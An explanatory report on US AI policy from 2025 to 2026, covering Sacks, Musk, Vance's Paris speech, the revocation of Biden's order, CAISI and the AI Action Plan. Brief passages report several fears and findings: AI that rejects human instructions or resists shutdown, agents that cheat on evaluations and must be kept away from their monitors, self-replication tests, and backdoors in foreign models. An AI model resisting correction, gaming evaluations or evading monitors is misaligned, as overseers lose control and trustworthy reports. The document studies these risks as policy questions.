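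Donors have paid for much of this field, and readers of its reports should know that. But the billion dollars covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, including technical research, so it isn't a publicity budget. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it backs nonpartisan work on the risks and also sees enormous potential in AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people fear other things, such as cheating, bias and losing their jobs. If the donors had bought public opinion, the public would probably share their main worry.

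At Davos in January 2026, Sacks said that optimism about AI was much lower in Western countries generally, according to *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026). This is another reason for doubt, because a pattern across many countries probably has broader causes than grants to American think tanks.

Motives matter a little when judging the probability of existential risk, because most people can't inspect a frontier model and have to rely on somebody's word. A company that benefits from being thought powerful and responsible is not a fully reliable source, and neither is an investor who benefits from light regulation. The remedy is more reliable sources, such as outside testers with access to the models. As Adelstein told Roytburg, the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it".

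### Who should hold the brakes

By September 2026 Sacks was pressing safety-minded AI companies to act consistently with their warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that the AI race could threaten humanity by the end of the decade, and Amodei had called on companies to slow down. Sacks said it made no sense to run a frontier AI company while believing that frontier AI would end humanity. He demanded that Amodei either explain how to make the technology safe or let someone else lead (Asianet Newsable, *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). He also asked why AI companies should need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

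Huang similarly told companies not to release a product if they aren't confident in it, according to a quote in an item linked from Business Today's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic’s AI consciousness training could have ‘disastrous’ impact*. His advice is sensible, but it leaves the decision with the company that would lose money by waiting.

The challenge to Amodei is partly fair, because Anthropic helps to drive the race it warns about and could stop. The usual defence is that if one careful company stops, less careful ones will carry on, so only a rule that binds everyone would slow the whole field. A company that stops alone faces the same problem that Sacks sees for countries. He told CBS News that if America paused, China would "race ahead". Companies also have a practical reason to want the government involved, since an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could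 run into antitrust law.

Amodei has also objected to the arrangement that Sacks prefers, saying on *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies governing themselves. Even people who suspect his motives may wonder whether a few chief executives should decide how much risk everyone else runs.

### How Sacks's position moved

Sacks never denied the risk as flatly as Andreessen did. In May 2025 he said on *All-In* that widespread job losses and a superintelligence growing beyond human control were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence, and he suspected an agenda. The August post was more dismissive, and that autumn he spoke mostly about motives and money. At Davos he criticized pessimism about AI for its effects on the country, calling it a "self-inflicted injury".

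In June 2026 he made a more specific concession, that an existing model posed a catastrophic risk, though not an existential one. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him describing AI as "the new climate change", an imminent catastrophe with very little evidence behind it. But he also said in the interview that Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, was at the level of a cyber weapon, and that he was open to evidence of other catastrophic risks.

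He told CBS News in September that the public mood was "becoming a panic", which he blamed partly on the election season. He also said that "these risks can be managed" and that he wanted to proceed safely. Calling the risks manageable implies that somebody has to manage them, so his dispute with Amodei had narrowed to who should do it and how quickly development should continue in the meantime.

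His latest worry resembles the one he used to mock. In remarks that circulated on 1 December 2026, he said his biggest fear was that a company would train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He called this "a recipe for Frankenstein" and had Anthropic in mind. In January 2026, the company had published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. In it, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude has moral status and thinks the question deserves caution.

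Suleyman had made the same argument in September, in a Reuters interview that CNA carried as *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness*. He said that teaching Claude it might deserve welfare would make it much harder to turn off or control, though he thought Anthropic had made the mistake in good faith. Sacks is less charitable, but both men attribute the danger to a training choice that developers could simply stop making.

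Even on those terms, Sacks now describes a way for humans to lose control of an AI system, and the system's lack of biological life wouldn't prevent this. His account is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster. If one company's training document could produce a superintelligence that rejects human commands, then leaving safety to each company, as Sacks prefers, looks like a poor plan. Suleyman asks for "collective norms" on what such documents contain. Sacks still opposes an agency with the power to approve models, and he hasn't explained who else would stop a company that ignored his warning.

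### Musk accepts the risk

Musk takes the risk of extinction seriously, but he still builds frontier models and resists some of the rules. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10 or 20 per cent, and said that the likely benefits outweighed that risk. Later that year he supported California's SB 1047. In September 2026 he and Sam Altman of OpenAI both broadly backed Amodei's call to slow down.

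He has been much less welcoming to rules on other subjects. In July 2025 his company xAI agreed to sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, but refused to sign the rest. It said the other parts were harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions overreach. At the end of that year xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data.

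Sacks asked Amodei why anyone would run a frontier AI company while fearing that the technology could end humanity, and the same question applies to Musk. Musk's record is also evidence against the idea that warnings about extinction are mainly a way to win regulation. He gave such warnings for years before he owned a frontier AI company, and since founding one he has fought in court against a law that would have burdened his competitors too.

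## What did Vance say in Paris?

Vice President JD Vance gave the new administration's first full account of its AI policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. Within a minute, he told the audience of heads of government and technology executives that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago".

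He meant the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration there warning that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks.

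The French hosts had shifted the summit's focus away from safety before Vance arrived. More than 1,000 people attended, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), and President Emmanuel Macron wanted an optimistic meeting about innovation, investment, the environment and wider access to AI. Vance went further than Macron in this direction.

### The four commitments

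Vance made four points, and spent most of the speech expanding on them. In the order of the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), they were:

1. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries. Companies would build the most powerful systems on American soil, with chips designed and made there.
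2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, so the administration would encourage growth. Vance complained about two European laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on privacy. He said some small firms found it easier to block European users than to comply with the GDPR.
3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship. He mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black.
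4. The administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path". AI would make people more productive and would never replace them, he said, and workers would have a seat at the table in major federal decisions.

Under the second point, Vance promised laws that would keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers" on a level playing field. The promise echoed Andreessen and Horowitz's 2024 agenda.

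The best-known line came in a passage about electricity. Vance said the AI industry needed reliable power and good semiconductors, but too many friendly countries were losing their factories and driving power stations off their grids. He said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. In context, he was mainly telling Europeans that they were neglecting industry. He also treated safety as a distraction from that work, although a country can build power stations and test AI models at the same time.

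A little later, Vance said that demands for the most aggressive regulation very often came from companies that already led the market. When "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is a milder form of Andreessen's bootlegger argument, since Vance wanted governments to examine such requests but didn't say they should refuse them all. He named no company. OpenAI, a prominent incumbent, was asking for the opposite in Paris, where Sam Altman told Sky News that Europeans didn't have to regulate more.

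Vance closed with a story about holding the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones, and that holding back on AI would endanger what Lafayette and the American founders set out to create. He granted that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" but said that "focus matters", without specifying which concerns should stay.

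### No mention of losing control

Vance's speech of about 2,400 words made no claim about extinction or people losing control of AI, not even to dismiss the idea. He used the word "safety" five times, but never to describe a particular way an AI system might fail.

Vance did talk about misuse by authoritarian governments, which he said had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He said the United States would close off their routes to capabilities "that threaten all of our people". A sword does only what its holder does with it, so his comparison of AI to a sword fits misuse but not an AI agent, which may be dangerous in anyone's hands.

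Others at the summit did raise the subject. Pierre Vandier, a French admiral who leads NATO's modernisation work, said that people would one day have to find ways to control AI "or else we will lose control of everything", according to the Associated Press report *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, published in the Los Angeles Times.

Vance's silence on existential risk is weak evidence of what he believed about it, since his reasons for light regulation (growth, competition with China, censorship, suspicion of incumbents) didn't depend on how likely he thought it was.

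### The declaration that two governments refused

More than 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, which was not legally binding. They pledged to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy" and sustainable for the planet, to narrow digital divides, and to protect human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity.

Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Vance refused to sign. His speech is the best guide to the American reason. He said that international rules should foster AI rather than strangle it, and he objected to governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) interpreted him as putting innovation above both regulation and international accords. The text's language on inclusion and gender equality may have been another obstacle,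 since the administration was closing diversity programmes at home.

Vance objected to regulation that he thought excessive. The British government refused to sign the declaration for a nearly opposite reason. It said it agreed with much of the text but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little discussion of the harder questions that AI raises for national security. Officials denied that they were following Washington.

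Two of the seven adjectives in the pledge concerned safety, if "secure" counts, and the text created no tests or limits for frontier models. The United States gave up very little protection against catastrophe by refusing to sign it. The refusal mattered more as a signal, because the United States had signed a warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park.

### How people received the speech

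Free-market groups welcomed the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting European-style precaution and contrasted the Paris summit with the 2023 summit, which Wired had called a "doom-obsessed mess". It argued that overregulating Western companies would leave the market to autocratic states.

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. He noted that Britain had since renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He also applied Vance's criticism of Europe to American states, warning that Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were considering laws like the EU's. He asked Congress for a single national strategy. Like Vance, both groups argued that regulation would do harm, and neither tried to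 show that loss of control was unlikely.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity in a statement the same day, which didn't mention Vance. Amodei thought that AI systems might match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and he wanted governments to deal more urgently with misuse, autonomous systems and economic upheaval. He also wanted democracies to keep their lead over authoritarian states, so he partly agreed with Vance. Vance's supporters could reply that Amodei runs the kind of company Vance warned about in his speech.

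That reply doesn't work against Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had no frontier model to sell. He also said the summit had missed its chance to take the risks seriously. Bengio had just led the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. The report listed loss of control among the possible risks and acknowledged that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was.

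Some safety specialists liked parts of the speech. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, welcomed Vance's promise to protect American AI from theft. In *Emergency blog post*, he wrote that security may last longer than safety as a political cause because hardly anyone in either party wants China or Russia to steal American models. He added that the promise would depend on details such as the security requirements in federal contracts. Better security would also reduce some catastrophic risks, because a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model.

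### Vance the investor

Vance worked in venture capital before he entered politics. He joined Mithril Capital, a firm Peter Thiel co-founded, and later started his own, Narya Capital, in Ohio. Thiel and Marc Andreessen were among Narya's backers. Thiel then gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Elon Musk is also among Vance's most prominent backers, according to the Inquirer's *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*.

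Vance was suspicious of incumbent technology companies before the administration took office. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, he said he worried that leaders of large technology companies were describing terrible dangers to get rules that would favour them. Sacks and Krishnan therefore didn't have to teach him the argument in the White House, though he could have learned it from his investor friends years earlier.

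Vance's link to technology investors has limits. As a senator, he praised Lina Khan, the Biden official who brought antitrust cases against large technology companies, and called for the break-up of Google. In GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions*, an analyst named Lieber judged him fundamentally opposed to centralised power and suggested that he might support data privacy rules, limits on children's use of social media and investigations of monopolies. Startup investors could welcome a case against Google, which competes with their companies, but privacy rules would often burden those companies too. Vance also has voters who fear for their jobs, and he spent a good part of his Paris speech on them.

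### His later statements on AI risk

Vance came closest to taking loss of control seriously in a New York Times interview in May 2025, three months after Paris. The columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of hand. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on if America stopped. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which competition between the two countries ends in disaster. He also said that the American government was not equipped to give moral leadership on AI, but that the Catholic Church was.

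Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* criticised Vance for praising AI's benefits in the abstract and hardly engaging with specific questions about its downsides. That seems fair on jobs. But his answer on a pause, "I don't know", was more open than anything in the Paris speech, and in it he treated losing control as a problem a government might one day face.

By September 2026, despite that summer's break-ins by AI agents, Vance was more dismissive. He told the New York Post on 14 September that he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life. *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (Arvinte, 2026), a Romanian account, reports that a slow erosion of privacy worried him far more than killer robots. He also worried about inequality and suspected that AI companies wanted regulation to shield them from antitrust law.

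That same week, he told AI companies at a conference in Los Angeles that if they were building Frankenstein's monster, they should stop, and not come to the government asking for rules. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he called their requests a "Trojan horse" and said Americans should not be scared. The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3 in *„Dacă tot creați monstrul lui Frankenstein, opriți-vă”*, saw his willingness to consider a real risk as a break with Trump, who was calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. But Vance's remark was conditional, and he had just told the Post that he saw no evidence for the danger. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) calls it a half-sceptical act, useful to Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism.

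On 29 September, after the White House meeting at which technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord, Vance said many Americans hear about AI and think of Skynet, the system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. "That's just not gonna happen", he said. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* also reports that he thought careless developers could release products that hurt people. He called hacking the most obvious harmful use of frontier models so far, and wanted companies to have better AI tools for defence. He said careful, deliberate regulation could make people safer, but he preferred to start with competition and existing product liability law, and add to them if they failed.

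This preference depends on his view of the risk much more than the Paris speech did. Liability law mostly works after the harm, when a court makes a company pay. That may be enough for a faulty product or a hacked hospital, but nobody could collect damages or try again with better rules after a permanent loss of human control. Starting with liability and waiting to see makes sense only if such an outcome is extremely unlikely or some other safeguard would prevent it. Vance's only argument for ruling it out was the comparison with a film.

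Vance's views changed mostly on other subjects. He became more specific about cyberattacks, surveillance and inequality, and more willing to say that some regulation could help. In Paris he had promised workers higher wages, but at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026 he warned that robots could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. He didn't mention existential risk in Paris, was uncertain about it in May 2025, and later flatly denied it.

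He softened the denial slightly at Samford. The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* quotes him as saying that superintelligence "will be just fine", so long as people remember that "man must be in control of the robots". Defending free speech in connection with AI had been his third point in Paris, although the magazine thought he was doing so for the first time at Samford. He asked Congress for a law to protect speech from AI censorship, but did not propose legislation on human control of the robots.

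## What did the administration change in federal AI policy in 2025?

The main legal change came on 20 January 2025, three weeks before Vance spoke in Paris, when Trump ended the requirement that large AI developers report their safety tests to the government. Federal testing of AI models, which had always been voluntary, continued under a new name. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan that is mostly about deregulation, data centres and exports, but it also gives federal agencies more safety work than Vance's speech suggested.

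### The end of the reporting duty

In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump revoked Biden's AI order along with 77 other orders and memoranda. The AI order, Order 14110, is 59th on the list, between one about COVID-19 vaccination and one about sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening paragraph, Trump complains about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but doesn't mention AI. The document reads like the delivery of a campaign promise, and it contains no argument about extinction or any other risk from AI.

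Three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump gave some reasons in Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that existing policies had become barriers to innovation, that AI should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and that the United States should keep and extend its "global AI dominance". He did not mention any danger from AI. He went further in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calling Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". He also wrote that he had revoked it under Order 14179, although he had revoked it three days before signing that order.

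The Biden order that Trump revoked required AI developers to report the results of any red-team tests they had run, but didn't require them to run any. Accounts often overstate this requirement. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, for example, describes an instruction to perform safety tests before releasing new models. The Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026) more accurately describes a requirement to share test results.

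Besides tests of hacking ability and of help with biological weapons, developers had to report any tests of whether a model could replicate itself or spread, which bear directly on losing control of AI. After 20 January 2025, no federal rule required companies to tell the government the results of such tests.

The reporting system was only partly in place when Trump stopped it. By January 2024, agencies had completed the tasks Biden set for the first 90 days, including requiring these reports, according to BABL AI's *White House Touts Key AI Actions Following Executive Order*. FedScoop reported that the Commerce Department then ran a pilot survey and called the information "vital". But the department never finalized its rule for quarterly reports, as ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* notes.

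The government stopped requiring reports on the largest models at about the time models began to cross the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and this timing mattered more than the size of the programme. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large training runs, estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, crossed the threshold.

### What the revocation left in place

Agency guidance can remain in force after a president revokes the order behind it, so Trump told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever his three advisers identified in their review as conflicting with the new policy. He also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The replacements, issued in April 2025, relaxed many of the rules but kept a chief AI officer in each agency and minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, such as decisions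 about someone's medical care or benefits.

*President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, noted that Trump's January rescissions didn't touch an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed a week before leaving office. Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, in a new order meant to speed up permits for data centres. Both presidents wanted more data centres in the United States and disagreed mainly about the conditions.

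The federal government also kept a legal basis for requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models with them. Biden had told the Commerce Department to write rules imposing this requirement, relying on an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Trump cancelled the instruction, but the White House confirmed in a letter, which Congress printed with his January order, that the emergency remained in effect.

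### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Revoking Biden's order didn't close the AI Safety Institute, because the order hadn't created it. The institute was small, with an initial budget of $10 million according to EA Crux Project's online reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. Its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it models to test, and it had examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart.

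The US AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and the administration didn't take its staff to the AI summit in Paris. In March, Wired reported that the institute had sent outside researchers a revised agreement that dropped references to "AI safety" and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias".

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, seemed to object more to the word "safety" than to the idea. At an awards ceremony on 27 May, he said people want somewhere to go and ask "Is this a safe model?", but added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a planned new name still included "safety" and that an early draft of the announcement left the institute's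 duties largely the same.

On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would replace the US AI Safety Institute. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which standards he meant, since the institute couldn't regulate or censor anyone.

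The list of duties under Lutnick's statement is much calmer. CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers, write guidelines and evaluate models for national-security risks. Three things were different:

- It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
- It would assess foreign AI systems, and look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in the systems of America's adversaries.
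- It would represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

An official could use the word "demonstrable" to keep CAISI away from existential risk, since nobody can show today that a model built in three years will escape its developer, the way testers can show that a current model gives useful advice about a pathogen. But "such as" leaves the list open, and the mention of hidden malicious behaviour shows that officials understood that possibility, at least in Chinese systems. Helping American companies resist foreign rules is a stranger job for a testing body because it gives the testers a stake in the industry's success.

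Lutnick gave no figures for staff or money. In a presentation to its advisory committee that month, NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay inside NIST, the standards agency that had housed the institute. Testing also continued. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described publicly how CAISI's testers had found security weaknesses in their products, and in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to provide early access.

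The centre changed its name again in the autumn of 2026. It was using the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by 16 October, when it published advice on AI incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. "Super intelligence" had become Trump's preferred term for AI, and he had posted that the White House would treat anyone who avoided it as "THE ENEMY!". The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's list of example risks still omits losing control of a superintelligence.

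Its work has changed more than its mandate has. The same NIST page features research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations. The October advice was for developers to limit what their agents can access and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. The second precaution is needed because agents don't always do only what people ask.

### What the Action Plan recommends

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025 at a summit in Washington. Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, co-hosted the summit, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The plan makes more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies but has no legal force of its own. Trump signed three executive orders the same day to carry out parts of it, covering data-centre permits, exports of American AI, and political bias in the models that agencies buy.

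These are the recommendations that most concern regulation and risk:

| Subject | What the Plan recommends | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules | Revise or repeal those that "unnecessarily hinder" AI | Federal agencies |
| Consumer protection | Review Biden-era investigations and seek to change past orders that burden AI | Federal Trade Commission |
| State AI laws | Weigh them when awarding federal money | States that want the money |
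| Political bias | Buy only from frontier developers that keep their models free of it | Developers that sell to the government |
| Frontier models | Test them for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Nobody; developers take part by choice |
| Interpretability and control | Start a research programme | Nobody |
| Biosecurity | Use only DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers | Institutions with federal research money |
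| Incidents | Add AI failures to emergency response plans | Federal agencies |

The only condition these changes place on frontier developers is that models sold to the government must be free of "top-down ideological bias". Developers don't have to let CAISI test whether a model can help with biological weapons before they sell it to the government or anyone else.

The Plan's treatment of open models has the same gap. The Plan calls the decision to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer" and says the government should encourage such releases. It makes no exception for models that do badly in CAISI's tests, although an open release, unlike other kinds, cannot be undone. This position is very close to what Andreessen asked for in 2023.

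The biosecurity section is stricter. Laboratories usually order DNA from specialist companies, and careful suppliers check who the customer is and compare the order with the genes of known pathogens. Biden's order had started a similar policy, but the Plan calls for enforcement instead of voluntary statements. Screening works whichever AI model helped design the pathogen, so it offers some protection even against untested models. A privately funded laboratory could still use a careless supplier.

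### Federal money for states with AI laws

The Plan's heavily hedged lines about the states were among those that drew the most attention. The Plan says that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds", but adds in the same sentence that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It does not define either kind of law.

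The recommendation is narrower. The budget office would work with agencies that have discretionary AI funding, meaning money they may award as they see fit, to have them consider a state's "AI regulatory climate". The agencies would limit an award if the state's rules might make it less effective. A state might, for example, require frontier developers to publish safety plans and also apply for a grant to train nurses to use AI. The safety law would not hinder the training, so on a literal reading the state should get the grant, but an official who read "regulatory climate" more loosely could refuse it.

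The Plan also calls for the Federal Communications Commission to assess whether state AI laws interfere with its work. These provisions do not override any state law. Three weeks before the Plan's release, the Senate had removed a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House tried again to limit those laws in December, using stronger language.

### Research on control, without the risk of losing it

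The Plan never mentions existential risk or loss of control. Its closest general statement is a promise in the introduction to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

America's AI Action Plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a given output. It therefore calls for DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to lead a programme on three problems: working out what is happening inside a model (interpretability), keeping a system within limits even when it misbehaves (control), and making a model harder to trick (adversarial robustness).

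America's AI Action Plan justifies research into making AI more predictable on military grounds. Commanders can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict, so the research would let the government use AI where lives are at stake. Someone afraid of a rogue superintelligence would ask for much the same programme, and could welcome it whatever the White House's reason for funding it.

The reason for studying control would start to matter if the research went badly. People who fear losing control of AI tend to think developers should slow down if they understand their systems less and less. The Plan includes no provision for slowing down. It recommends studying control while companies build as fast as they like, which makes sense if the worst likely outcome is an unreliable tool but is risky if the system could resist correction. The Plan's low estimate of existential risk is clearest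 here, though its authors may simply have thought that China would win if America waited.

### Who wrote these documents

Neither of the two January orders identifies who drafted it. On 20 January, Trump assigned the review of actions taken under the 78 revoked documents to the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils. On 23 January, he assigned the AI part to Sacks, Kratsios and the national security adviser, and told the same three to write an action plan within 180 days. The technology investors and executives thus took charge of AI policy just after the decision to scrap Biden's order.

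Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed the Plan's introduction. According to Wikipedia, Dean Ball was the primary staff drafter. Judging by what Ball and Sacks had published, including Ball's earlier proposal with Kokotajlo, the passages on evaluation and control seem more likely to be Ball's work than Sacks's, but nobody has released the drafts. In a White House (2025) press release, Sacks stressed the need to "avoid Orwellian uses of AI", his usual concern, while Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable".

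### What companies asked for in March 2025

The White House invited public comments on the AI Action Plan in February 2025 and received more than 10,000 by mid-March. The Plan included some of what the largest developers requested.

OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year. It proposed that developers work voluntarily with the federal government, including on testing, in exchange for protection from state rules on frontier models. The Plan includes voluntary testing but offers no such protection. Only Congress could have reliably provided that protection, so the administration may have supported the idea but lacked the power to carry it out.

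Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up its ability to test powerful models for national-security risks. It got much of this. The administration renamed the institute CAISI, but the Plan gives it a part in more than fifteen recommendations and assigns it to lead the testing of frontier models, though without a budget for these tasks. This is awkward for Sacks, who later claimed that Anthropic used fear to capture its regulators, because the Plan he signed in July 2025 included much of what the company had asked for on testing. However, voluntary tests put little burden on competitors, so he could accept this part of the Plan and still object to binding rules.

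OpenAI and Google both asked the government to defend their use of copyrighted material to train models. The Plan doesn't mention copyright, but Trump sided with the companies in his speech at its launch, saying they couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from. Courts were already hearing lawsuits between publishers and AI companies, however, and his remark did not bind the judges.

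## Does the race with China justify leaving frontier models unregulated?

The full title of the Action Plan begins *Winning the Race*, and the main opponent is China. In June 2025, according to MeriTalk, Sacks told a conference in Washington that Trump had directed him in his first week that "the United States has to win the AI race". A month earlier, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, had said at a hearing that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules.

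Sacks has pressed this argument hardest. At Davos in January 2026 he cited the prospect of 1,200 state AI laws and said "I worry that we could lose the AI race", as Bove reported. In June he told Fox Business that America was only six to nine months ahead and that overregulation could give China the lead. The next month Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released its Kimi K3 model, which beat the best American models on some coding tests. Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and plans for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race", he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

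Unlike the complaints about censorship and regulatory capture, this argument might persuade someone who takes the dangers of AI seriously. It needs four claims to be true:

1. The country that leads in AI will lead in economic and military power.
2. America's lead over China is small.
3. Regulation would cost American companies more time than that lead allows.
4. China would not restrain itself in return.

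### What a lead of a few months is worth

Hardly anyone disputes that falling far behind in AI would weaken a country. AI already helps people write software, find flaws in other people's software and do research, and armies want all three. But the rules in dispute would delay developers by weeks or months, so the case against regulation also depends on showing that a short delay would have lasting effects.

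One explanation for why a small lead would matter is that AI will soon improve itself, allowing whoever is ahead to pull away for good. Sacks can't easily use this argument because he thinks companies keep overtaking one another, in which case a country that falls behind in March can be ahead again by June. The Chinese model Kimi K3 fits his description. The research firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July 2026, but by September it had dropped to ninth behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly have a much better reason to fear coming second, but they also have more reason to fear that the winner won't be able to control the AI it has built.

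A more ordinary explanation is that customers stay with whatever they adopt first. Chinese companies release many of their best models as open-source, or "open-weight", downloads and charge little for using them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports figures from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, for a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models. In August 2026, seven of its ten most-used models were Chinese. In mid-2025, however, companies selling closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, took 96 per cent of the revenue there.

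Chinese models compete with American ones for users, and a late American release could lose some. But the Chinese models gained their users while American developers had no federal duty to test their own models. Price and openness probably explain more of that success than American regulation does.

### How long is the American lead?

Researchers usually measure the American lead in months. They take a Chinese model, find an earlier American model that did equally well, and count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI has done this with its index of general ability for models since 2023. CAISI (2026) did it for DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The British government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*,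 which looks at a newer model.

| Measured by | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, general ability, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five subjects, April 2026 | About 8 months |
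| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 against closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 against closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Sacks's six to nine months is compatible with several of these figures, though it sits towards the top of the range.

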